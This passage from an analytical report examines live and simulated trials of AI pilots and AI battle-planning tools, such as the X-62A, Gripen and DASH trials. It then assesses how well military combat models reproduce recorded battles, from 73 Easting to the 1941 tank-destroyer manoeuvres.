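Safety also limited which tactics the flights could test. The agents broke no training rules in the 2023 campaign. If those rules included the limit on gunshot angles, the live fights had none of the nearly head-on shots that had worked well against Banger.

The agent had perfect information in the real aircraft, as it had in the simulator. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it didn't have to find its opponent with sensors, because it received data from the other aircraft, probably fewer than a hundred numbers describing its state. In combat it would have to work these out from radar, infrared cameras and warning receivers. Warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared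 cameras lose aircraft against a sky with little contrast. If an enemy jams GPS, a jet's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. The F-16's pilot may have been trying to win, but he wasn't trying to hide, and Search notes that the X-62A had not faced a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary.

### Flights since 2025

In Swedish trials on 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an AI agent built by the German company Helsing, took control of a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. Its task was combat beyond visual range, in which pilots manoeuvre and fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D and tracked it with data from real sensors, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. The test team varied the starting distances and speeds and sometimes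 withheld command-and-control data.

Centaur flew the jet and recommended when its pilot should fire. The pilot did not fire because the target was a crewed training aircraft, as Sprenger reported for Defense News, so the flights did not test whether a missile would have hit. Helsing (2025) describes Centaur's control of the aircraft as human-level but published no score against human pilots. Centaur had trained by self-play in a Gripen simulator, gaining the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's experience. Self-play left the Go program KataGo with weaknesses that an adversary needed a great deal of practice to find, and three flights are far too few to reveal similar weaknesses in Centaur. A possible next step is a simulated fight between two AI-enabled Gripens and two ordinary ones.

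Have Remy, an American project that flew in autumn 2025, tested AI agents at evading missiles simulated in software. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomized settings. The best moved up through more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A jet, over about half a dozen flights. A crew took off and pressed "go" on a tablet, and the agent then flew the jet until it evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

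Most, but not all, of the manoeuvres were familiar to fighter pilots. Aerospace America describes one flight in which the agent turned left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling. This lifted the crew out of their seats in a wide outside turn that ended in a dive. The manoeuvre may be a good new tactic, or it may work only against the simulated missile. The flight could not show which, because the missile was still a program. It did show that the aircraft could fly the manoeuvre, which matters for a tactic found by search.

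Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". The testers judged whether the agents behaved in flight as they had in simulation, and all three participants interviewed by Aerospace America agreed that the method had achieved this. The testers did not judge whether the agents escaped every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. The project has not published whether the selected agents ranked in the same order in simulation as in flight.

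Another project, HAVE HEAT, connected the X-62A's agent to a real infrared sensor in April 2026, and the agent used it to intercept a live T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company does not give the number of failed attempts or describe the T-38 as trying to escape. Still, using a sensor to find the target was a clear advance on having the target transmit its position. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers will add a radar next.

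| Trial | Opponent | Source of data about the opponent | Weapons | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Human in a simulator | Exact simulator data | Damage cone | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | Simulated | "Some differences" from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | The opponent itself | No live fire | Safe flight; winner withheld |
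| Gripen E, 2025 | Crewed Gripen | Onboard sensors | Recommended shots | No score |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulation | The missile was simulated | Behaviour matched simulation |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared sensor | None fired | 27 intercepts |

Across the trials in the table, real aircraft and sensors have steadily replaced simulated ones. The trials still lack live weapons and an enemy free to jam, hide or use decoys, partly because of the risk of shooting down a test pilot.

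In summer 2026, an AI agent also flew a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. The Air Force is converting a small group of these jets, so future trials will not depend on the single X-62A. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in the announcement of the flights that "many hard questions remain" about combat AI in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare" (DARPA, 2026).

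### Plans in eight seconds

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments test software that helps battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Companies typically get two weeks to build a tool, and the Air Force then compares crews who have it with crews who do not.

In the DASH-2 trial in summer 2025, AI tools and human staff chose weapons and aircraft to strike given targets. The AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That makes the AI about 400 times as fast per plan. Major General Robert Claude, who gave these figures, said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force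 AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. For one tool, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts could be right if the human crews also made many mistakes, but the same error rate produces more faulty plans when there are more plans. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70 percent validity, 1,800 of 6,000 would be faulty, and an officer who spent one minute checking each plan would need 100 hours to find them. Unless software can also check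 the plans, checking takes up much of the time saved in planning.

The problems in DASH-3, held in September 2025, were harder. They ranged from routine tasks, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled navy ship as it drifted. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans. The humans took about 19 minutes, while AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

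The comparison is between the best of several tools and human performance in general, so the optimizer's curse applies to the 97 percent figure, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it judged.

The experiment was also hard on the human crews. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to handle ships and electronic warfare, and one relatively junior participant had only two years' training. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The crews and the AI tools all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot some of what they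 had read. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, openly acknowledged these conditions. The results suggest that AI is very good at processing an unfamiliar briefing quickly, but not that experienced planners produce bad plans half the time in their own jobs.

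The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or states whether they knew which plans came from software. A judge can check that an aircraft has enough fuel or that a weapon suits its target. But nobody flew the plans, so the judges could not see whether a tanker would arrive on time or a jammer would work.

If the judges relied on the same briefing data as the planners, they would also have missed any errors in it. Suppose a spreadsheet gives a missile an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, but the true figure is 40 percent. If the shots are independent, a plan that assigns two missiles to the target would appear to have a 96 percent chance of success but actually have a 64 percent chance. The plan would pass both the software's assessment and the judge's. Firing missiles on a range would expose the error, and a better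 field test would also include an opposing force that could move the target.

The simulation could not fully include weather, which was a known gap, so people added events such as a closed airfield by hand, a practice called white carding. White carding is a sensible way to see how planners cope with a surprise, but it covers only surprises the organisers think of. The cloud that spoiled plans in DASH-2 is an everyday condition, and Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus of the work.

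Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan that units can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Later events have combined more tools and people without testing the plans themselves much more rigorously. *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (DefenseScoop, 2025) describes a November 2025 experiment with three other American services and close allies, which again focused mainly on speed. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports a two-week trial in Las Vegas in June 2026 that combined tools from earlier DASH events. In the latest DASH, veteran operators wrote the scenarios and changed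 the rules of engagement while crews were working, but *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no viability scores for it. The work remained in an unclassified laboratory.

### WarMatrix

WarMatrix, a US Air Force system, combines wargames, combat simulations and AI on one platform. The Air Force first used it in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 participants played six moves, each covering 24 hours of a fictional war. The US Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes AI as speeding up analysis, while people remain central to planning and adjudication.

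The published results mainly concern time. An older wargame took 12 to 18 months, and the U.S. Air Force briefing *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix* claims that users cut development timelines by 70 to 80 percent. If that cut applied to the whole process, it would take about two and a half to five and a half months, a large gain for a staff that wants to examine more concepts. However, the battle outcomes came from AFSIM, an existing Air Force simulation, and WarMatrix produces them sooner but does not make them more accurate. The next section covers how well such combat models reproduce real battles.

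The briefing's roadmap includes AI that generates courses of action and a mode in which people play against an AI opponent. If the planning AI learns by trial and error in AFSIM and its plans are also tested there, a plan that exploits a flaw in AFSIM will count as a success. Testing the plans in an independent model would be better, but it would still miss any errors the two models share. Shared errors are likely if the builders of both models used the same intelligence about the enemy.

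Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war, even on the American side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into the models (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. Assigned personalities made no significant difference in Lamparth's experiment with earlier AI models, so somebody would have to check that such personas behave like different people.

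### NATO's experiments

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025 to test whether language models could run and play a wargame. When AI played a complete game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). In the next phase, people played with AI assistance, and the AI taught the rules well but was poor at applying them accurately. After the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, the AI followed them significantly better.

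The experiment tested whether the models followed the rulebook. It did not test whether they played well, or whether good play came from exploiting rules that misrepresent war, as EURISKO's did in Traveller. The Centre published no error rates. The most useful finding for an automated search is probably the failure of the AI-only game, because its plausible story could have hidden the procedural failures from anyone who read only the summary. The problem may be temporary, since better formatting fixed much of it.

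In the same month, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a separate wargame with NATO defence attachés to test AI as the adversary. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) sets the goal that the AI's actions reflect a unified national strategy over time. Such coherence is useful in an opponent, but it does not make the opponent accurate. An AI can consistently pursue a strategy that the real government would never choose, and real governments are not always consistent.

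The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes another NATO-linked trial, in which participants played a wargame of a historical battle twice on the first day, once with a chatbot's help and once without. Using a real battle gives the game a factual starting point. But players learn from their first attempt, so comparing the two games cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of practice.

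### Chinese equivalents

Little is reliably known about China's trials. The War Zone notes that the People's Liberation Army is reportedly working on projects with aims similar or identical to those of Air Combat Evolution and AlphaDogfight. This supports the view that China is interested in AI pilots, but the report gives no test conditions or results and doesn't cover whether Chinese planners use AI to develop operational concepts. A reported win in a Chinese simulator would raise the same questions as Falco's win: what the agent could see, how the weapons worked, and whether the opponent had time to adapt.

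American planners have little evidence for simulating Chinese decisions, because China has not recently fought a major war that they could observe. Niewood expects adversaries to think differently and perhaps to set different limits on AI. The lack of recent combat limits China's modellers too. They can study their military's equipment and exercises closely, but they have few recent records of how its commanders and units behave in combat.

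### From tactics to operational concepts

No publicly known live trial has tested an operational concept that an AI system originated. The unfamiliar turn in Have Remy came closest, but it was a tactic for one aircraft against one missile. Nobody carried out the courses of action produced in DASH. GE 26 examined future operational concepts only in a wargame, and the Air Force has not attributed any of them to AI.

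AI tools have also been used in combat. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that one had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). His account is stronger evidence of usefulness than a laboratory score, but it concerns a tool that people used within their own operation.

No such trial has been made public, but one could have taken place in secret. The Air Force withheld even the results of its dogfights, and Niewood said it already uses AI tools to explore "concept of operations" development for its own side. It could keep such work in a classified simulator indefinitely. A live trial with many units would be harder to hide, though observers might see the exercise without learning that AI had suggested the idea behind it.

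A technical obstacle also separates flying one aircraft well from designing how a whole force fights. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that even in studies of larger groups of aircraft, each agent receives an individual reward that carries no information about how its ally is doing. An agent trained that way has no incentive to draw fire so that its partner can attack. Such cooperation is central to operational concepts like AirLand Battle.

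DARPA plans to use the converted F-16s in beyond-visual-range trials with several aircraft at once. The trials could test whether AI agents cooperate in the air as they do in simulation, and perhaps whether a new formation tactic works against human pilots. Testing a concept on the scale of AirLand Battle would also require ground forces, supply units, headquarters, and an opposing force free to try to defeat the plan.

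## Tests of combat models against recorded battles

A plan that wins in WarMatrix or any other simulation deserves no more trust than the combat model that scored it. The obvious check is retrodiction, which means testing whether the model reproduces the result of a real battle when given its starting conditions. Analysts have done this surprisingly rarely, with mixed results.

### How a model computes losses

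Lanchester's rule for losses, described earlier, is known as the square law. For an attacker of strength $A$ and a defender of strength $D$, the rates of loss are

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -K_d D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -K_a A$$

where $K_d$ and $K_a$ measure how fast one defender and one attacker destroy the enemy. The law strongly rewards concentration. Suppose 1,000 Blue tanks meet 1,400 equally good Red ones. In a single battle Red wins with 980 left. If Blue can catch Red in two groups of 700 and fight them one after the other, Blue wins both fights and ends with 141.

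Lanchester also proposed a linear law, in which losses depend on the product of the two strengths. Equally effective forces then trade losses one for one, so Blue loses however it arranges the fighting, and 400 Red tanks survive. A concept for defeating the enemy piecemeal therefore works under the square law but not the linear law, and an AI system searching for concepts would favour or reject it depending on which law the programmers had picked.

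Modellers can also build in the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, divides each side's losses by its strength and takes the ratio:

$$\frac{\text{attacker's loss rate}}{\text{defender's loss rate}} = \frac{K_d}{K_a}\cdot\frac{1}{F^2}, \qquad F = \frac{A}{D}$$

For the sides to break even at $F=3$, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. If 900 tanks attack 300, and each defender destroys 0.09 tanks an hour while each attacker destroys 0.01, the attackers lose 27 tanks in the first hour and the defenders lose 9, which is 3 percent of each force.

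Davis found that the rule changes with scale. Even if it holds in every sector of a front, an attacker who concentrates on a few sectors will typically break even across the whole theatre at about 1.5 to 1. In mobile fighting, where the defender has no special advantage, the break-even ratio may be 0.8 or 0.9 to 1. The ratio depends on reserves, command and how quickly each side can move reinforcements, none of which are included in a model of one sector.

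Entity-level models avoid such formulas by tracking every vehicle and drawing random numbers to decide each shot, but they need far more data. In WARSIM, an American training simulation, each pairing of weapon and target has its own tables, which vary with range, movement, angle and how much of the target is exposed, according to a developer who commented on the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017).

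Combat models also need detailed maps. The program checks whether a gunner can see a tank by drawing a line between them and testing whether the ground rises above it. A rise three metres high and 50 metres across can hide a tank, but it may fall between the points of a map that records height every 100 metres. Simulated tanks would then open fire at 2,000 metres when real ones would meet at a few hundred, and the model would overstate the performance of the side with the better long-range guns.

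Theatre-level wargames are coarser still, and often divide the map into hexagons with average terrain. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) reports that officers wrongly concluded from such games that some regions were impenetrable. Light infantry always did badly in studies that added up each division's firepower, but more detailed analysis with realistic terrain could show it to be highly cost-effective for certain missions.

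### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal were modellers, and their paper grew out of a 1989 workshop of people who had built and used military simulations. They argued that the Pentagon increasingly depended on models that often rested on "a base of sand". The models calculated losses in great detail but left command, tactics and strategy hidden in their input data, although history suggests that these largely decide wars. Some organisations accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Estimates of the fewest divisions NATO needed to hold its front ranged from 15 to 45, and the analysts presenting them did not at first mention the disagreement.

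In *Models, Data, and War*, Stockfisch (1975) examined the firepower scores that analysts used to express a division's rifles, tanks and guns as one number, and found little evidence for the relative weights given to each weapon. He also described how organisations used untested output from one another's models as input and treated it as fact. He recommended moving talent from building models to field experiments and the study of past wars.

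It is harder to establish how much has changed. In 1997 Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation founded by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, could list only five American combat models that anyone had validated. The institute's 2005 review added only its own work. In 2018 three US Army analysts responded to the institute's criticism. They said that the Army's simulations met strict Pentagon standards, but also that models of human behaviour are not often suited to checks of outputs such as losses.

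A model can meet validation standards largely on expert opinion. *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition* (Cady, 2018) describes how 22 experts validated JCATS, a widely used entity-level simulation. In 424 tests, they rated how well it represented aspects of combat, such as urban fighting, on a scale of 1 to 5. Expert ratings can catch absurd results, but they can't catch a mistake that the experts share.

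A commenter on the Dupuy Institute's 2017 article, writing as someone involved in the Army's work, said that the Army has benchmarked its campaign models against the 2003 invasion of Iraq since 2007. This test against a real war weakens the claim that nobody checks the models. However, the invasion was one-sided, so a model could reproduce it and still be badly wrong about two evenly matched armies.

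### Kursk, the Ardennes and 76 smaller battles

Historians have compiled daily records of two huge Second World War campaigns, the Ardennes and Kursk, to test combat models. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* reports that the Ardennes records matched the categories of an Army model that the Army never finished. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted several of Lanchester's laws to the daily losses in both campaigns. None fitted well, and with suitable coefficients they all fitted about equally badly. The records of these campaigns, among the best-recorded in history, therefore can't be used to determine whether Blue should fight Red's tanks in two groups.

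Lawrence plotted the ratio of the two sides' numbers against the ratio of their casualties for 628 engagements fought between 1904 and 1991, and found mostly noise. Davis and Blumenthal accept that raw numbers explain little, but argue that the data make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation and training. However, an analyst may not know some of those values until the battle is over, so such models are better at describing battles than at predicting them.

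*Validating A Combat Model (Part V)* (Lawrence, 1997) reports how well the Dupuy Institute's own model predicted the winners of 76 mostly battalion-sized engagements. The first run treated both sides' troops as equally capable.

| Period | Engagements | Larger side won | Model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 74% | 57% |
| Second World War | 23 | 87% | 74% |
| After 1945 | 30 | 47% | 73% |
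| All | 76 | 67% | 68% |

Overall, the model correctly predicted the winner of one more engagement than the rule "pick the larger side" did. It was clearly more accurate than the rule for engagements after 1945, so it contains some information that a head count lacks, but the rule was more accurate for both world wars.

Lawrence then used each error to calculate how much better one side must have fought, entered that as a factor and ran the model again. The model was then right 84 percent of the time. Because each factor came from the battle the model then had to reproduce, this figure measures how well the model can be adjusted, not how well it predicts. Lawrence recognised the problem, and argued that the factors are meaningful if they stay consistent for the same army. In four battles of the 1982 Falklands War, the British needed factors between 1.7 and 2.4, and someone who knew their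 level of training might have guessed 2 beforehand. In some Second World War battles, however, the factor seemed to favour the wrong side, apparently to compensate for another fault in the model.

Losses were harder to predict than winners. According to the Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read*, the model predicted average losses of 5.75 percent for attackers and 17.93 percent for defenders, but the actual averages were 9.50 and 26.59 percent. Its predictions were especially poor when one side fought on regardless of casualties. Multiplying the predicted losses by 2.5 made them roughly match the recorded losses in seven battles against the Japanese, and the same multiplier worked for the Viet Minh and similar armies after 1945. This is the most encouraging result of the tests, because a correction derived from one set of battles worked on another. To use it in a forecast, though, an analyst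 has to know in advance which armies will fight on regardless of casualties.

The sample was limited to cases that earlier researchers had already compiled, and the Vietnam records include estimates of enemy losses. The institute was also testing its own commercial product, although it published unflattering results. Few owners of combat models have published anything as detailed.

### Better records: the Mojave Desert and 73 Easting

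Training exercises supply the detail that military archives lack. At the US Army's National Training Center, brigades fight a resident opposing force with lasers instead of shells. Instruments record every shot and log each vehicle's position as often as every six seconds. In 1991 Lester Ingber and colleagues compared these exercises with Janus, an older entity-level simulation. They concluded, as a proof of principle, that Janus could represent battalion fights well.

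Cady replaced some of the standard inputs of JCATS with the centre's data on the chance of a hit, the rate of fire, the speed of units and the spacing between vehicles. Over 300 runs of a company-sized battle, with variations in mission, enemy and terrain, the new data had a highly significant effect on the ratio of losses, the speed at which forces shrank and the volume of fire. The experiment showed that the choice of inputs matters a great deal, but not that the new results were closer to real combat. Conditions at the centre also differ from war, since nobody there fears death and units face much less jamming.

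The Battle of 73 Easting, in the 1991 Gulf War, is a real battle recorded in comparable detail. On 26 February an American armoured cavalry regiment ran into Iraqi Republican Guard units in a sandstorm and destroyed them with very few losses. Researchers interviewed the crews soon afterwards, surveyed the ground and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. Part of the fight began when American tanks crossed a rise that their commander called imperceptible, the kind of feature that a coarse map leaves out.

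A record that good lets an analyst ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. Stephen Biddle did this in 1996 by simulating the battle with the Janus model. American losses rose sharply when the Americans lacked their advanced technology, such as thermal sights, and also when the Iraqis corrected their mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions and too few sentries. He concluded that technology had brought victory with so few American losses because the Iraqis' mistakes had left them exposed to it.

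This conclusion is plausible and would be hard to reach by any other method. But Janus can be checked against the historical record only under the conditions of that afternoon. Nobody can test its prediction for a better-prepared Iraqi force. The record is also one-sided. As Cady points out, interviews after a battle omit the dead and usually the enemy, and a deception that worked might not appear in them.

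### Casualty forecasts for the Gulf War

Pentagon wargames before the same war reportedly predicted tens of thousands of American combat casualties. The actual number was about 600, including roughly 150 killed in action. The Dupuy Institute describes the error as several orders of magnitude, which seems exaggerated, since a forecast of 20,000 would have been about 33 times too high. All the other known forecasts were also too high.

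Part of the explanation is that the models were built for a different war. In November 1990, when Washington was considering an attack on the Iraqi army in Kuwait, Davis and Blumenthal found that most analysts were using models that focused almost entirely on defence by American forces. Those models also understated the advantage attackers gain from surprise, rapid manoeuvre and flank attacks.

The forecasts may nevertheless have been useful. The wargames reportedly led to major changes in the American plan, so the predicted losses were for an operation that never took place. If the original plan really was worse than its replacement, the models ranked the two plans correctly but got the numbers badly wrong. The war was also not a fair test of the forecast, because when a prediction persuades a commander to change plans, no one can observe how the original plan would have turned out.

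### Uses that survive without prediction

Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, set four conditions for validating a model as a predictor. People must be able to observe and measure the situation being modeled. Its structure must stay constant both over time and when conditions the model leaves out vary. It must also be possible to collect ample and accurate data about it. The flight of a tank shell meets all four fairly well. A campaign fails at least three, because enemies change how they fight, morale and weather vary whether or not the model includes them, and major wars are rare.

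A model that fails these conditions can still be useful. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, argued that almost no central combat model had been validated and that most never could be, but found six legitimate uses for them. One is bookkeeping, because using a model can force a staff to account for every truck and shell. Another is suggesting ideas that somebody then tests by other means.

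For an automated search, the most important use of a combat model is the a fortiori argument, in which the model's known errors all favour the side that loses. Optimistic simulations are therefore much better for rejecting concepts than for approving them. Suppose a simulation leaves out traffic jams, breakdowns and air attacks on supply columns, and the advancing force still runs out of fuel on the fourth day. Including those problems would only make the result worse, so the concept can be rejected with some confidence. If the force had arrived with fuel to spare, the same simulation would have proved very little.

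Defenders of combat models argue that the models can rank options without predicting outcomes. In *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver agree that the Pentagon's large models were severely flawed, but object to critics who treat them all as bare Lanchester equations. In a modern simulation, the coefficients change with terrain, preparation and tactics. The three also argue that an equation can hold for a large battle even when the explanation used to justify it is false, just as the gas law holds although molecules are not billiard balls.

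A ranking is most convincing when the same option comes first even as analysts vary everything they are unsure about. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, propose that a model can be called valid for this kind of exploratory analysis even when its data are too uncertain for prediction. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* places the burden of proof on the research strategy rather than the model, so analysts must justify their choice of models and their sampling of cases, and show that their conclusions follow.

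Combat models can be used to rank options as long as the options differ in ways the models represent. In 2010 Davis pointed out that leaving out a factor is the same as assuming it has no effect, and that factors such as leadership and determination can change results twofold. If only one of two plans depends on the missing factor, the ranking can easily reverse.

Suppose 900 tanks defend a position, and the attacker can send 1,000 openly or 800 by surprise. In a square-law model that ignores surprise, the open attack wins with 436 tanks left and the surprise attack fails. But if surprise actually doubles the attackers' rate of killing, the surprise attack wins with 485 left. Running the model a thousand times with different tank quality or weather would not reveal this unless the model included surprise. New operational concepts are particularly exposed to this error, because older models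 may leave out what makes a concept new.

### Why reproducing the past is weak evidence for a new concept

Dupuy argued for historical tests for decades, yet he conceded in the Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) that history cannot predict, if only because future armies will use different weapons. A model that reproduces every tank battle since 1940 has not been tested on a battlefield watched by thousands of cheap drones. It may still handle fuel, roads and artillery correctly, which gives some credibility to those parts of a new concept but much less to the part that is new.

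Each battle also has only one recorded result. If an attack had a 70 percent chance of success, a perfect model would still pick the wrong winner three times in ten. With 76 battles, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so the test could hardly distinguish a good model from a somewhat better one. Analysts can improve the fit by adding factors, but each factor tuned to known results makes further successes weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

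Language models make this problem worse because their training texts include a great deal of military history. A model asked to judge the attack on Goose Green in the Falklands may simply repeat from those texts that the British won. In the NATO-linked wargame of a historical battle, a chatbot advising the players might have been trained on accounts of how the battle ended. The contamination can also be indirect. If a language model sets the parameters of an ordinary simulator, its training can lead it to values that reproduce the known result, even if its output never mentions that result.

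People also let prior knowledge influence their tests. Before the Dupuy Institute's test, a colleague of Lawrence's multiplied all First World War losses by four because he knew from experience that the model needed the adjustment. An institute can give a new analyst an obscure battle and withhold the outcome, but it is much harder to know what a language model has read. Removing the names may not prevent the model from recognizing a battle if the forces and terrain are distinctive. Battles fought after the model's training are safer, but there are few of them, and reliable accounts of both sides can take years to appear. Unpublished unit records would be better still, where armies have kept them.

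Another check is to change a decisive fact. A tester could describe the Battle of 73 Easting to a language model but give the Iraqis alert sentries and well-prepared positions. If the model still predicts a lopsided American victory with hardly any American losses, it is probably repeating the historical result. If it predicts a harder fight, it has at least responded to the change, but nobody can tell whether it responded by the right amount, because the altered battle never happened.

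## Exercises and wargames whose lessons were later tested in war

An exercise or wargame takes place before the war, so nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome, as analysts can adjust a model they test on old battles. In a few cases, enough records survive to compare what an armed force learned beforehand with what happened when it fought. Often one rule or assumption decided the result of the exercise or game, and later combat showed whether it was sound.

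### Guns that tanks could hardly hurt

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 convinced many American officers that massed tanks would overrun an ordinary infantry division. Gabel's *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* (1985) traces the US Army's answer, the tank destroyer. The concept was to pool anti-tank guns in fast battalions under higher headquarters and send them together against any tanks that broke through. Its main advocate was Lesley McNair, the general in charge of organising and training the ground forces.

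The Army tried out an early version in two large manoeuvres in 1941. Umpires calculated losses using the U.S. Army's *Umpire Manual* (1941), which was issued under McNair's name. Under its rules, tanks could destroy an anti-tank gun only by overrunning it before an umpire ruled them out. The manual acknowledged that supporting artillery and machine guns would destroy some guns in a real attack. It left those losses out because guns are hard targets, the losses would be fairly small, and umpires had no practical way to calculate them. A correction let mortars, cannon and infantry silence a gun, but not destroy it.

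A rule like that can decide a battle. Suppose 40 tanks need five minutes to reach 10 guns, and each gun destroys one tank a minute. If nothing can hit the guns, they have time to destroy 50 tanks, so no tanks arrive. If supporting fire knocks out two guns after each minute, the guns destroy 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 tanks in successive minutes, for a total of 30. The other 10 tanks arrive, and all the guns have been knocked out.

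In Louisiana in September, anti-tank guns frustrated two armoured divisions at nearly every turn, and McNair praised the mobile gun defence. Yet only one battalion from the three mobile groups fought a major action against tanks, and the ordinary divisions' own guns scored most of the kills. In the Carolinas in November, the armoured side lost 844 tanks in six days, 82 more than its two divisions were supposed to have, because tanks ruled destroyed returned to action at midnight. Jacob Devers, the head of the Armored Force, blamed the umpire rules for the armoured forces' defeat.

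The rules only partly explained the result. Observers also blamed the tank units for attacking piecemeal and with too little infantry. The Armored Force accepted this criticism and reorganised its divisions to include more infantry, which helped it later. The anti-tank units, which had won, received less critical scrutiny.

Planning for the tank-destroyer programme was well under way before the manoeuvres, and their results seemed to confirm it. In August, War Department planners had proposed 220 anti-tank battalions, about a quarter of the Army's ground fighting strength. Within days of the Carolinas manoeuvres, the Army ordered 53 tank-destroyer battalions and took the anti-tank battalions away from the divisions, although the divisions' own guns had done most of the anti-tank fighting in Louisiana.

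The first tank destroyers fought in Tunisia in November 1942. German tanks there usually advanced slowly with infantry and artillery, protected by their own anti-tank guns, and seldom charged alone. Under the corrected manual, the 37-millimetre gun was effective against medium tanks at up to 500 yards, but in Tunisia it could damage most German tanks only from the side or rear, at less than 400 yards.

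At El Guettar in March 1943, a complete tank destroyer battalion and a company from another stopped about 50 tanks and reported destroying 30. The battalion lost about 20 of the 28 gun vehicles it had in action, and the other company lost seven. This was the only time in the North African and Italian campaigns that an undivided battalion stopped a concerted tank attack. Commanders usually split the battalions to protect their infantry. When massed German tanks attacked in the Ardennes in December 1944, the tank destroyers were too scattered to assemble.

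Gabel calls the doctrine "fundamentally flawed" because it prepared soldiers to fight tanks without supporting arms. Its defenders blamed weak guns and commanders who misused the battalions. This defence is hard to refute completely because the war never tested the concept as written. But commanders dropped the doctrine because front-line infantry needed the guns immediately, and a better exercise could have revealed that need. The vehicles themselves were very useful for supporting infantry and destroying pillboxes.

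The manoeuvres also gave American formations valuable experience of teamwork and combining different arms, according to the catalogue description of Gabel's later study, *The U.S. Army GHQ maneuvers of 1941*. An exercise can train an army well even if it misleads the army about a concept.

### The dice before Midway

Japan planned to invade Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, in June 1942 and to destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. Senior commanders rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the game and acted as chief umpire.

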